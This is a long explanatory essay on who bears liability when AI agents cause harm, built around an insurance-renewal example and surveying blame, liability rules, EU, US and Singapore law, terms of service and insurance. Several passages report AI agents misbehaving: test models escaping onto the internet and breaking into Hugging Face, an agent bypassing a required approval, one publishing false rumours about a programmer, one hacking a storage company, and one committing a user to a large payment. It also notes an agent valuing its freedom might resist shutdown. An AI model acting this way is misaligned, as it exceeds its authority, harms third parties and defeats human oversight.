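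*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) discusses research on voting which shows that groups can have this problem without any machine. Suppose three managers at Dana's deployer agree to release the agent only if it is both accurate and clear about exclusions, and they vote on each test separately. Ana thinks it passes both. Ben thinks it is accurate but unclear, and Cleo thinks it is clear but inaccurate. Each test gets two votes out of three, so the company releases the agent, although Ben and Cleo both think it isn't ready. Only Ana favours the release, and she couldn't have brought it about alone. The paper cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that a procedure of this kind can avoid both gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person decides everything.

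But the managers chose their voting procedure together and could have changed it, so the company can be to blame even if no single manager is. Responsibility can also be divided according to each person's role. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already does this, and that it can cover the creators of autonomous weapons as well as the officers and civilians in charge. A deployer could similarly record who wrote the agent's standing instructions, who tested the agent and who signed the commission agreement.

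Blame may also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human nearest to an automated system may be blamed for something they had little control over. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led the operators to think a valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open. Many accounts nevertheless blamed the operators. Dana had a similar problem with "Done, $1,140". She could tell from it that the agent had bought a policy, but not what the agent had said to get the policy.

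Adding an approval screen can shift blame onto a user who had little control over what went wrong. Anthropic's experiment with testers showed that people often approve even dangerous commands, so a deployer can't reasonably assume that users have read what they approve. Whether approval makes Dana responsible should depend on how plainly the screen showed her the answer and whether she had a real chance to change it. Asking her a single question about water damage would pass this test. If the deployer buried the answer among forty others above a large green button, knowing that few people would read them, it would be more to blame for the false statement than she would.

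## How a loss should be divided among user, deployer and developer

Dana's deployer may deserve more blame than she does for the false statement about her house, but that doesn't settle who should pay for the flood. Someone who did nothing wrong can still be the right person to pay, if making them pay prevents similar losses or spreads them in a way that is easier to bear. A rule prevents losses only if it affects someone who changes their behavior because of it.

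### Why penalties have to reach people and companies

Rewards and penalties keep human agents in line, but the threat of losing money, freedom or reputation doesn't normally deter an AI agent. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots maximise whatever their programmers tell them to.

Developers might be able to build such concerns into AI agents, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An AI agent that valued its own bank balance would have a reason to favour the insurer that paid it, a kind of conflict that agency law tries to prevent. One that valued its freedom might resist being shut down, which is one of the few sanctions available. If Dana's agent accepted the flood exclusion because it misread the policy, the threat of a fine would not have helped it understand the policy.

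Arbel (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company owned by humans and run by AI systems that would hold property and make contracts in its own name. Because the AI systems would need the company's assets to pursue their goals, the company should respond rationally to the threat of liability. This assumes that the AI systems have lasting goals of their own, which a program for renewing insurance doesn't need. An article by Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), gives a historical reason for doubt. For two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would still have human owners, but AI systems would do the officeholders' work.

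For now, the penalty has to fall on people and companies that can change what the AI agent does. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, said at a panel in October 2026, according to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." A deployer that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to install the software controls that Desai and Riedl recommend in place of incentives.

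### Who, when and by what standard

Kolt wants liability to compensate people whom AI agents harm and to make companies and users more careful. He asks who should be liable, when, and under what standard of care.

Kolt doubts that blame is a good basis for deciding who should pay, because everyone involved could attribute the harm to the AI agent's autonomy. Agency law could make this worse. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much she controls the agent, so a company could reduce its liability by controlling its AI agent less. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In Dana's case, both criteria favor making the companies pay, because they have the test results, can change the program and have more money. The criteria can also conflict. If a rich company could not have prevented a loss, making it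 pay would compensate the victim without helping to prevent similar losses.

Kolt finds two rules in the Restatement useful for deciding when liability should arise. Under section 7.04, a principal is liable for a wrong that the agent committed within its actual authority or that the principal ratified. Under section 7.05, a principal is liable for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. A rule like the second would cover a deployer that tested its AI agent badly. Section 7.05 is limited to foreseeable harm, however, and Kolt questions whether this limit suits software that is so hard to predict.

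As with blame, a court could relax the limit by asking only whether the company could foresee the kind of error. Yao (2026) accepts in *Acting with AI* that this test helps show that somebody had a duty of care, but notes that it doesn't determine how to divide fault among several parties.

The Restatement holds an agent with special skills to a higher standard of care. By analogy, an AI agent built for insurance would have to do better than a general assistant. Kolt worries that companies like OpenAI and Google would then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to smaller companies with less reliable products. Courts could reduce this danger by basing the standard on the job the company offers to do. A general assistant advertised for insurance renewals would have to meet the same standard as a specialised one.

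Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, which makes them hard to apply when a program acted. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging the program's conduct by what a reasonable person would have done. Where the law requires an intention, they would presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. The people and companies that use the program would be liable, and none of them could lower their duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent. If a human clerk would have been careless to write "no water damage" without checking, a deployer could not defend itself by saying that a program wrote it.

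Several parties may share liability for a loss. Ayres and Balkin discuss a language model that accuses a real person of invented crimes. They would require its designers to take care in choosing training data, filtering output and testing, and would not let a warning excuse a poor design. A user who published the accusation without checking it could also be liable, although Ayres and Balkin expect that users will need to check less as models become more reliable.

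### The candidate rules

Under **negligence**, a company or user pays only if it took too little care, so careful companies have less to fear from introducing a useful product. But Dana would have to prove what the deployer should have done differently, and that doing it would have prevented her loss. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2023), in *The law and economics of AI liability*, point out that both are hard to prove when even the producer could hardly foresee the error. They add that it is hard to define how closely users should monitor an AI system.

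Negligence by the user is no easier to establish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an AI agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction. A user who tells it to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, but little else. The paper predicts that more users will count as negligent once the typical failures of AI agents become common knowledge.

Yao would address missing evidence by requiring the company that controls the records to keep a tamper-evident log. If the log is missing or selective, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against the company, or make the company prove that it took care. This would help Dana if the deployer never recorded what the subagent did, but not if the log is complete and nobody can tell from it why the model ignored the exclusion.

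Under **strict liability**, the company pays for the harm its AI agent causes, however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains that a court applying negligence must determine both the right level of care and the level actually taken, while under strict liability it needs to observe only the harm. Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts can't observe, because the company saves money whenever a precaution costs less than the harm it prevents.

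The victim must still prove that the agent's error caused the loss. A river flooded Dana's house, and her claim depends on whether a competent agent would have bought flood cover. Without this requirement, the deployer would in effect insure her against every purchase she later regretted. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares such problems to medical malpractice, where it may be uncertain whether proper treatment would have cured the patient. Some courts compensate patients for the lost chance of recovery. Under this approach, if a competent agent would have found flood cover in 60 percent of such cases, Dana would receive $6,000.

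Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against the second condition. It would exclude AI agents once they became common, just as their wider use increased the total harm. The first condition is also an obstacle, because a task such as renewing insurance is not dangerous in the way that using explosives is.

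Under **product liability**, the company pays if its product was defective. Herbosch argues that AI agents mostly resemble ordinary products, so the law needs adjustments for their complexity and opacity but no overhaul. Every language model makes some mistakes, so a single wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. A victim may have to describe a safer design, which is difficult for someone who can't inspect the existing one. Herbosch would make a defect easier to prove by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad batch of steel.

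*Product liability for defective AI* (Buiten, 2024) proposes defining a defect by how much each side controlled the risk and knew about it. This would favour Dana, who had little control or awareness, but not a programmer who knowingly switched off an agent's safety checks.

Under **vicarious liability**, one party pays for another's wrong, as an employer does for an employee's. Making users liable for their agents' wrongs would give victims someone to sue, and users benefit from the agents' work. But Dana can't retrain the program, and Yao compares a user who only sets a goal to a client who hires an independent contractor. Such a client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Since a victim can't sue a program as they could a human contractor, Yao would place liability on the developer or deployer that gave the program its powers.

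An employer's liability seems a better model for the deployer, which profits from the AI agent's work and can change how the agent operates. But an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and a program can't be careless in the ordinary sense. A court would need a standard like Ayres and Balkin's to decide whether the program's conduct counts as a wrong.

### What each rule does to the total cost

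Suppose a renewal has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10,000 loss. For $30 per renewal, the developer can cut the chance to 0.5 percent, for instance by running a second program that compares the exclusions in the old and new policies. The user can check the policy herself, which takes $60 worth of her time. Her check cuts the chance from 2 to 1.2 percent, or from 0.5 to 0.3 percent if the developer has taken its precaution. Assume for now that the developer is also the deployer and can pay for any harm.

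| Who acts | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $200 | $200 |
| User only | $60 | $120 | $180 |
| Developer only | $30 | $50 | $80 |
| Both | $90 | $30 | $120 |

The best result is the lowest total, which is also the goal in Shavell's models. Here the developer should take its precaution and the user should not check, because her check would save only $20 once the developer has taken that precaution.

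If users bear every loss, the total is $180. Users check because spending $60 saves them $80, but the developer has no reason to spend $30 on its precaution. In principle, users could pay the developer to take the precaution, and each would still be $100 better off after covering the $30. But they can't see the precaution, so, like the buyers of Akerlof's used cars, they have no good reason to pay more for a quality that a dishonest seller could also claim.

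The result is even worse if users trust the product too much. Users who believe the chance of loss is already 0.5 percent won't check, and the total rises to $200. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) finds a similar effect in a model where an algorithm advises a human operator. If the operator is strictly liable and overestimates the algorithm's accuracy, the manufacturer exploits this by investing too little in quality.

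If the developer is strictly liable, it will take the precaution, because paying $30 for it and an average of $50 in compensation costs less than the $200 it would pay without it. The average total cost is therefore $80. Users don't check because they expect full compensation.

Negligence also leads to a total cost of $80 if courts know that the precaution was worth taking and can tell whether the developer took it. The developer then spends $30 to avoid liability, and users bear the remaining $50. But if users can prove the omission in only one case in ten, the developer does better to skip the precaution, because its expected liability is at most 10 percent of $200, or $20. Product liability gives the same results if courts treat the missing precaution as a defect. Vicarious liability leads to $80 if the company pays for the program's errors and to $180 if the user does.

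In this example, strict liability is better than negligence only because the precaution is hard to see. A reliable log or an independent audit would remove much of that advantage. Courts could also undermine strict liability by treating a user who didn't check as careless. If users then checked every time to protect their claims, the total would be $120.

When the developer and deployer are different companies, Dana can't be expected to know which of them caused the error. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that two companies are well placed to agree by contract how to share the risk. Dana could then claim from the deployer, which would recover the money from the developer if the fault lay in the model. This works less well for a small deployer that has to accept a large developer's standard terms.

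### How jurors divide fault

In an American trial based on fault, a jury may have to assign each party a percentage of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people do this when an AI system is involved. Each of 199 American participants read short descriptions of two accidents, drawn from four scenarios that included a data loss and a fake kidnapping. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

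In the first round, 36 percent of participants gave the AI system some of the fault. When they had to reassign that share, they gave part of it to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure.

Suppose a juror assigns 40 percent of the fault to the AI agent, 40 percent to the deployer and 20 percent to Dana. If the agent's entire share goes to the deployer, she recovers $8,000 of her $10,000. If half of it goes to her, she recovers $6,000, although she did nothing different. The participants decided alone and heard no lawyers, so real juries might do better.

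Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect the full amount owed from any one defendant, which helps when blame has shifted to a user with no money. It would not help Dana when blame has shifted to her, because her own share of the fault would still reduce her compensation. A judge could address that problem more directly by telling jurors to count the AI agent's errors as the deployer's.

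### Careless and risky users

The example assumed that users could take few worthwhile precautions, but some take little effort. Suppose that adding "keep my present cover" to the instruction takes Dana one minute, worth $0.50, and cuts the remaining chance of loss from 0.5 to 0.3 percent. This reduces the expected loss by $20, but if she expects full compensation she has little reason to do it. The usual solution is to reduce or refuse compensation when the victim neglected a worthwhile precaution. For users of AI agents, this rule should apply to plain mistakes, such as ignoring a direct question about floods, but not to a failure to audit the agent's work.

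Yao applies a similar division to a case that the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay that, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would look first to the companies if the agent could commit him to payments without a spending cap or confirmation. Yao would also assign Heyneman some of the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

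Users may also gain from risks that fall on other people. Suppose the $10,000 losses fall on third parties and a task is worth $50 to the user. With the precaution, the task costs society $80, so it isn't worth doing. Under negligence, a careful company passes on only the $30 for the precaution, so the user goes ahead. Under strict liability, the price rises by the full $80, so she drops the task. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is the original analysis of this difference between how carefully people do something and how often they do it.

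But an average price doesn't discourage a user from making her use riskier, for instance by turning off every confirmation. The company could charge more for that setting, or she could bear part of the liability to third parties. Shavell's later survey shows that no liability rule based only on each side's care can lead both sides to choose the right care and the right amount of activity.

### Prices and innovation

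Strict liability would make AI agents more expensive, but the average user who bears her own losses need not be worse off. If she pays $50 more for the service than she would under a negligence rule, but no longer bears an expected loss of $50, she breaks even. The costs would fall unevenly, though, unless the company set prices according to the size of the possible loss, because someone insuring a small flat would help to pay for mistakes with large houses.

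Holding AI agents to a stricter rule than people could also push users towards a worse service, because a human broker who makes more mistakes but pays only for the careless ones might look cheaper. Herbosch raises another concern, about systems that benefit people who don't pay for them. A company that pays for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefit may offer too little of a useful product. These are reasons to limit strict liability or to subsidise some uses, but they hardly apply to an insurance renewal, where most of the benefit goes to the customer.

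### Dogs, wolves and models without a deployer

Animals, like AI agents, can cause harm but have no money or legal duties. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal pays for the harm it does, however careful the keeper was, while a dog's owner is strictly liable if he knew the dog was dangerous. By analogy, a deployer that knows its AI agent invents answers would have little excuse.

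Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School and his colleagues classify AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether someone controls and answers for them. The examples come from an interview in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot, with its mistaken discount | Fox: an AI agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
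| More dangerous | Pit bull: an AI system that the military uses | Wolf: an AI agent that empties someone's crypto wallet while nobody controls it |

The classification is useful for deciding which AI agents to keep away from sensitive places. A bank's website might refuse any agent that doesn't identify its owner, and a shop might let it browse but not buy. The classification is less useful for dividing a loss. Dana's AI agent probably counts as a Pomeranian, but that doesn't settle whether she or the deployer is its owner.

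An AI agent may also seem ownerless only because nobody has found its owner. Yao discusses what appears to be the same incident as the fox example. The operator had reportedly given the agent broad freedom to contribute code and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the attack before it appeared. Yao would base the operator's liability on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs.

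Open models, which anyone can download and modify, make it harder to find a responsible company. If Dana ran one on her own computer and connected it to her email and bank card, she would in effect be the deployer. It would be reasonable to expect more of her, since she chose the tools and could have set a spending limit. The developer has less control over such a model and may earn nothing from it. If it owed $50 for each of a million free downloads, it would owe $50 million and would probably stop publishing models. Under the scheme Harvard Magazine describes, the creator of an open model could still be liable for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

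### Insurance

Liability does little to deter a company that can't pay. Suppose a start-up with $4 million handles 100,000 of the renewals in the example. It would owe about $20 million without the precaution and about $5 million with it. It would go bankrupt even if it spent $3 million on the precaution, and most victims would get little.

Compulsory insurance would give victims a source of payment. It could also restore the incentive to take the precaution, because cover would cost about $15 million less with it. But the insurer can offer that discount only if it can verify the precaution. If it charges every company the same, a company gains nothing from being careful. Unlike Dana, an insurer can at least demand logs and tests, by making them a condition of cover.

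Insurance is also a better way to bear the losses that remain. A $10,000 loss might use up Dana's savings. A company that handles 100,000 renewals a year, each with a 0.5 percent chance of such a loss, can expect about 500 losses and treat them as an ordinary expense. If the losses are independent, the number will usually be between 450 and 550.

The assumption that losses are independent is weaker for AI agents, because thousands of them may run on the same model. If a faulty update has a 0.5 percent chance of causing all 100,000 losses at once, the average cost is still $5 million, but the insurer must be ready to pay $1 billion. Experts at the October panel warned that different companies' systems may share vulnerabilities and that rapid change makes the risks hard to price. They discussed a proposal to copy the arrangement for American nuclear power, in which operators carry private insurance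 and contribute to a common pool after a major accident. That arrangement also caps the industry's liability, and a similar cap would give AI companies less reason to prevent the largest accidents.

If nobody can trace a harmful AI agent to an owner, its victims may have no insurance policy to claim on. Weinstock proposes industry-funded pools or government-run compensation funds. A fund would pay victims without a long search for someone to sue, but if every company contributed the same amount, careful companies would subsidise careless ones. Contributions could instead rise with the powers a company gives its AI agents and fall if it makes them traceable.

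## Who is liable under current law and contracts

Funds to compensate victims of AI agents have still only been proposed, so in December 2026 Dana has to rely on older law about defective products, negligence and insurance brokers, and on the terms of service she accepted. What she can recover depends on where she lives and what kind of loss she has suffered.

### Product liability in the European Union

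The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm that their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, even when it runs on the manufacturer's own servers, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

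Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An AI agent released earlier stays under the old rules unless the company later changes it substantially. If a state is late, its consumers have to wait for the national law, because a directive can't by itself create duties between private parties.

The deployer normally counts as the manufacturer of the AI agent, and the developer as the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the victim can claim full compensation from either company. Neither can exclude this liability in its terms of service.

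A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

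These rules help a claimant more when a company hides a log than when it never kept one. A company must disclose only the evidence it has, so a deployer that never recorded its subagent's steps does not breach this duty by failing to produce a log. The directive's preamble treats the lack of a logging function as grounds for presuming a defect only where the law required one. The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include software for pricing life and health insurance but apparently not an agent that renews home insurance.

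The directive also covers only some kinds of loss.

| What the AI agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Orders the wrong dose of a medicine, and the user falls ill | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes, as destroyed data |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data served a professional purpose |
| Sends the user's medical letters to a seller | No, not for the loss of privacy alone |
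| Pays too much, or buys the wrong insurance | No, because the loss is purely financial |

The program's mistake cost Dana an insurance payment, which is a financial loss, but it did not cause the river damage to her house. Most of the harm that a shopping or booking agent is likely to do its user is also financial.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with some of these cases. It covered fault-based claims for any loss recognised by national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

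### Negligence and product liability in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. According to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright, victims who can't prove intent are likely to argue that a company released a product without reasonable safeguards when it should have known the product was risky. They may also claim that the product was defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in a case brought by a mother whose teenage son had taken his own life.

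That ruling helps people whom an AI system has physically harmed. It is less useful to people who have lost money, since strict product liability in American states generally covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself. Under the economic loss rule, many courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship.

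In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Because the rule covers defendants who "used" AI, Dana couldn't use this defence if a third party sued her over something her AI agent did.

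The change is limited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which the defence had succeeded, and noted that victims must still prove every element of their claim. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. A deployer can still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

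So in California, Dana's deployer could not argue that the agent made the decision on its own. It could still argue that the model was at fault or that Dana should have read her policy. To answer either argument, she would need to know what happened during the renewal.

### Intent in computer-misuse law

Hacking laws mostly punish people who meant to break in, but an AI agent may exceed its authorised scope because it is pursuing its goal, with no malicious intent (Alston & Bird, 2026). The company running it may not know this has happened.

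The problem became urgent in July 2026. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models found a way on to the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, and carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. These agents were taking part in their developer's own test and served no user, so the breach raises no question about what a user had authorised or whether an agent was loyal to her.

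The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Amazon sued Perplexity, requires a different state of mind for each offence. One offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Another requires intent to defraud, and a third requires knowingly transmitting code and intentionally causing damage. Cohen and colleagues see the best prospect for liability in section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers intentionally accessing a computer and recklessly causing damage. They argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards while leaving the model some connection to the outside world.

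This argument has a gap, because that section requires only recklessness about the damage but still requires intentional access, and OpenAI's staff had meant to keep the models inside the test. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread further and done more damage than he expected. But Morris had released his program so that it would enter other people's computers. A prosecutor could therefore rely on the case more easily against someone who sends an AI agent to break in than against someone whose agent breaks in while pursuing another goal.

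Attributing the program's intention to the company would close the gap, but no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system caused the intrusion. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* adds that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. If none of them intended the access, there may be no intent to attribute to the company.

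Victims can also sue under the Act if they have lost at least $5,000, but they too have to prove a violation. California and other states have similar laws. Dickinson Wright reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's law, and that OpenAI is contesting the suit.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record can rebut a charge of recklessness, but it can also prove one if it shows that the company knew about a serious danger and went ahead. A badly advised company might therefore prefer to write less down.

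### The AI Agent Accountability Act and other bills

On 1 October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill to deal with the intent problem. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face civil and criminal liability if they did not build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group.

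Under the bill, a developer's fault would depend on what it did before the break-in. A prosecutor would have to show that the company neglected reasonable safeguards against a danger it should have known about, but not that anyone intended the break-in. Courts can use test results and internal emails to assess what people at the company did and should have known.

The rule for operators is less clear, at least in MeriTalk's summary, because it applies when the AI agent "recklessly causes" the damage. A court would have to decide when a program is reckless. In a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead said that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that version, Alice, whose assistant broke into a storage company to sign her up for a class, would probably not be liable, because she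 had told it to ask before any high-impact action.

Reports conflict on the bill's status. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it. A day later, LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* mentioned only plans to introduce it. Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. The bill also faces political resistance. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

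At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, the law professor Paul Ohm proposed giving consumers their own right to sue developers and deployers over cyberattacks by AI agents. He would also make the companies strictly liable for serious physical injury or death. Neither proposal would cover Dana's case, because it involved no hacking.

A few other federal bills come closer to it. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would classify AI systems as products, allowing product liability claims (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). According to Reason's critical commentary *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), developers would be liable for harm, including emotional distress, caused by a lack of reasonable care. Senator Warner introduced his AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine).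 In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

### Singapore's analysis of negligence

The fullest official analysis of negligence by AI agents comes from Singapore, where IMDA consulted more than 20 lawyers and other experts between March and May 2026. Most thought that contract law and negligence could deal with many cases, though consumers would have trouble proving their claims. The resulting paper focuses on these two areas, covers agency law only briefly, and makes no policy recommendations.

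A victim must first show that the defendant owed her a duty of care. In Singapore this requires foreseeable damage, a close enough relationship between the parties, and no policy reason against a duty. Dana and her deployer have a direct relationship. But the developer of Alice's assistant had never heard of the storage company that the assistant broke into, as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* observes. The storage company also had no contract with the developer, so it couldn't rely on any promises the developer had made to the deployer.

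The next difficulty is foreseeability. IMDA distinguishes between foreseeing a risk of harm, the type of harm and the exact way the harm happens. The exact way generally doesn't have to be foreseeable. For example, a company that runs a trading agent can foresee that the agent may lose money, so it could be liable if the agent causes financial loss by stealing from other people's accounts, even if nobody expected theft.

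This helps victims, but much depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" would cover almost any harm an AI agent causes online, whereas "loss from a cyberattack" would let the provider of a class-booking assistant say that it had not foreseen that type of harm. Some members of the group would go further and treat unpredictability itself as foreseeable, since everyone now knows that AI agents do unexpected things. They mentioned an agent that bypassed a required approval and released a software change while the head of engineering was off work. If courts accepted that view without limits, foreseeability would exclude hardly any claims, though victims would still have to prove carelessness.

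Many members worried most about causation. A bad result may come from the user's instruction, the deployer's software, another company's tool, or the model. Even an expert with access to all the code may be unable to say how much training data would have been enough, or whether the data were varied enough to represent real conditions. Members who had considered this kind of evidence thought it nearly impossible for a victim to pinpoint what went wrong. Others replied that courts have always dealt with incomplete evidence and can divide responsibility among several parties.

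Some members wanted each company's standard of care to depend on how close it is to the final use. A developer would test for general faults such as made-up answers, and a deployer would guard against the dangers of its own service. By that standard, Dana's deployer should have made its agent compare exclusions, and the developer should have reduced the model's tendency to fill empty fields with invented information. Other members thought developers should do more because they have the most control over the model.

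The group considered strict liability as an alternative. Under one version, a single company would compensate the victim and could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. That would spare Dana the dispute over who in the chain caused the harm. The Business Times objects that strict liability gives a company no reason to test its agent properly, because the payout is the same whether or not it does. But a company with a well-tested agent should have fewer accidents to pay for.

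Some members also saw a parallel with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case about a reservoir that burst and flooded a neighbouring mine. Under its rule, a landowner who brings something dangerous on to his land is liable if it escapes, even if he was not negligent. Others were reluctant to call AI agents dangerous. The comparison fits agents that break out of a test better than an agent working on the website its user sent it to.

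Two British papers, neither binding on courts, show a similar division. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warned in a July 2025 discussion paper that nobody might be liable for some harms caused by autonomous AI systems. It discussed giving such systems legal personality as a possible response but made no recommendation. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, published a draft statement on liability for AI harms in January 2026. The draft relies on existing principles, such as negligence, and treats AI systems as having no legal personality.

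### What the terms of service say

Before any of these rules can help Dana, she has to overcome the limits on liability in the contract she accepted. The table shows how three large providers limited their liability to American consumers. It gives the version of each provider's terms because companies often change them. The last two columns show the most Dana could claim for a service costing $20 a month and for a free one.

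| Provider and version | Limit on liability | At $20 a month | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is more | $240 | $100 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fees for the past 6 months or $100, whichever is more | $120 | $100 |
| Google, May 2024 | Fees for the past 12 months or $200, whichever is more | $240 | $200 |

Even the highest of these sums is less than 3 percent of a $10,000 loss. Anthropic's terms also made the user responsible for all actions the service took based on her instructions. OpenAI and Google required business users to indemnify them, that is, to cover their costs if a third party sued over the business's use. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has since updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

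A business that builds an insurance agent on such a model therefore can't easily recover its losses from the developer, and has a reason to pass the risk on to users. IMDA's group warned that if every company in the chain can disclaim responsibility for what its AI agent might do, the loss ends up with the consumer, who has the least power to negotiate and knows the least about the risks. The group wanted disclaimers to describe an agent's limits in language that users understand, and thought developers shouldn't advertise reliability and then disclaim it.

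Consumer law limits these terms to varying degrees. In the EU, consumers are not bound by terms that inappropriately restrict their rights when a company performs badly. Providers often have separate terms for European users. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company must provide a service with reasonable care and skill and can't contract out of that duty. Singapore has laws against some disclaimers. In California, a contract can't excuse a company from liability for its own fraud, deliberate harm or violations of law, but courts can enforce a cap on liability for ordinary carelessness unless they find it unconscionable or the service affects the public interest.

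### Insurers' exclusions

Even if a deployer is liable, its insurer may refuse to pay. In January 2026 exclusions for generative AI became available from Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage. A claim like Dana's would more likely fall under professional liability insurance, which covers faulty advice and services. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for such policies. It excludes claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI, which would include claims about an agent that renews home insurance.

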